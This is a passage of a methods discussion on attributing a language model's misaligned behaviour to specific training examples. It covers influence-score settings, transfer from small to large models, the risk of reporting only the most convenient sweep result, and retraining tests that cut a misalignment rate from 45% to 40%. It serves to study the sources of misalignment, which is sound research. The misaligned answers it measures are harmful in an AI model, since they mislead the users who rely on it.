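The objection is much stronger for behaviour that a large model learned in pretraining, because nobody will repeat the whole run several times. One alternative is to restart from a late checkpoint, but this tests only what the examples did after that point. Another is to retrain a smaller model, but the evidence on whether results transfer is mixed. Wang and colleagues' weights, computed on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in the 2-billion version and 13.6 in the 27-billion one, but by only 2.8 in Llama 3.1 8B. Paulo and colleagues found that filtering usually worked best with scores from the same model. On career advice, the scores from some pairs of models were negatively correlated. A test on a small model therefore supports a claim about that model and makes the same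 claim about the large one more plausible, but does not establish it.

### Does a sweep invite picking the convenient result?

A sweep over settings gives an investigator several rankings to choose from. A company that wanted to clear a data supplier could publish one that ranks the supplier's documents low. Even an honest investigator can go wrong by retraining on every list and reporting only the one that worked best. Suppose six lists have no real effect, and the measured change for each varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the six will then appear to lower the misalignment rate by about 2.5 points on average.

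Running only one setting would hide this problem, because the investigator would still have chosen that setting and readers could not see how much depended on the choice. Using planted cases to fix the main setting removes most of the investigator's freedom to choose. The investigator then publishes every run in the sweep and treats the retraining test of the list from the main setting as the result. Tests of the other lists are exploratory, and any list that looks promising needs fresh retraining runs.

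Keeping some questions out of the selection also helps. Paulo and colleagues computed scores from half of their questions and found that the scores worked about as well on the full set, so holding questions back may do little harm to the scores. Keeping a benchmark untouched can be difficult. Wang and colleagues consulted their separate benchmark while choosing the target and strength of the reweighting, so they describe it as a validation set, not an independent test.

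### Leads and findings

An investigator looking for leads can tolerate false alarms, since each takes only a few minutes to read. Heavy damping, high temperature, correlation instead of covariance, and scores from a smaller model are all acceptable, provided the sampler does more than add random noise to the weights. Combining the top examples from several settings is better than keeping only those on which the settings agree, because requiring agreement would discard the strange document in the table. Schoenegger and Roth found little agreement between families of attribution methods, so using more than one family is likely to turn up additional candidates.

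Claiming that training examples are responsible for a behaviour requires more evidence than treating them as leads. The settings should come from planted cases, and the posterior should be narrow enough that narrowing it further at the same damping ratio does not change the signs of the top scores. Covariance is the better measure because the claim is about the size of an effect. Above all, removing examples and retraining the model should confirm the ranking. The published local BIF settings, with damping ratios from 1 to 5,000, have not passed these tests for tracing harmful behaviour, so for now they are suitable only for finding leads.

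A successful investigation might find that fine-tuning without the 200 examples it identified lowers the misalignment rate from 45% to 40%, while removing 200 random ones leaves it at 45%. That would justify taking the identified examples out of the dataset, but not saying that any one of them caused a particular answer.
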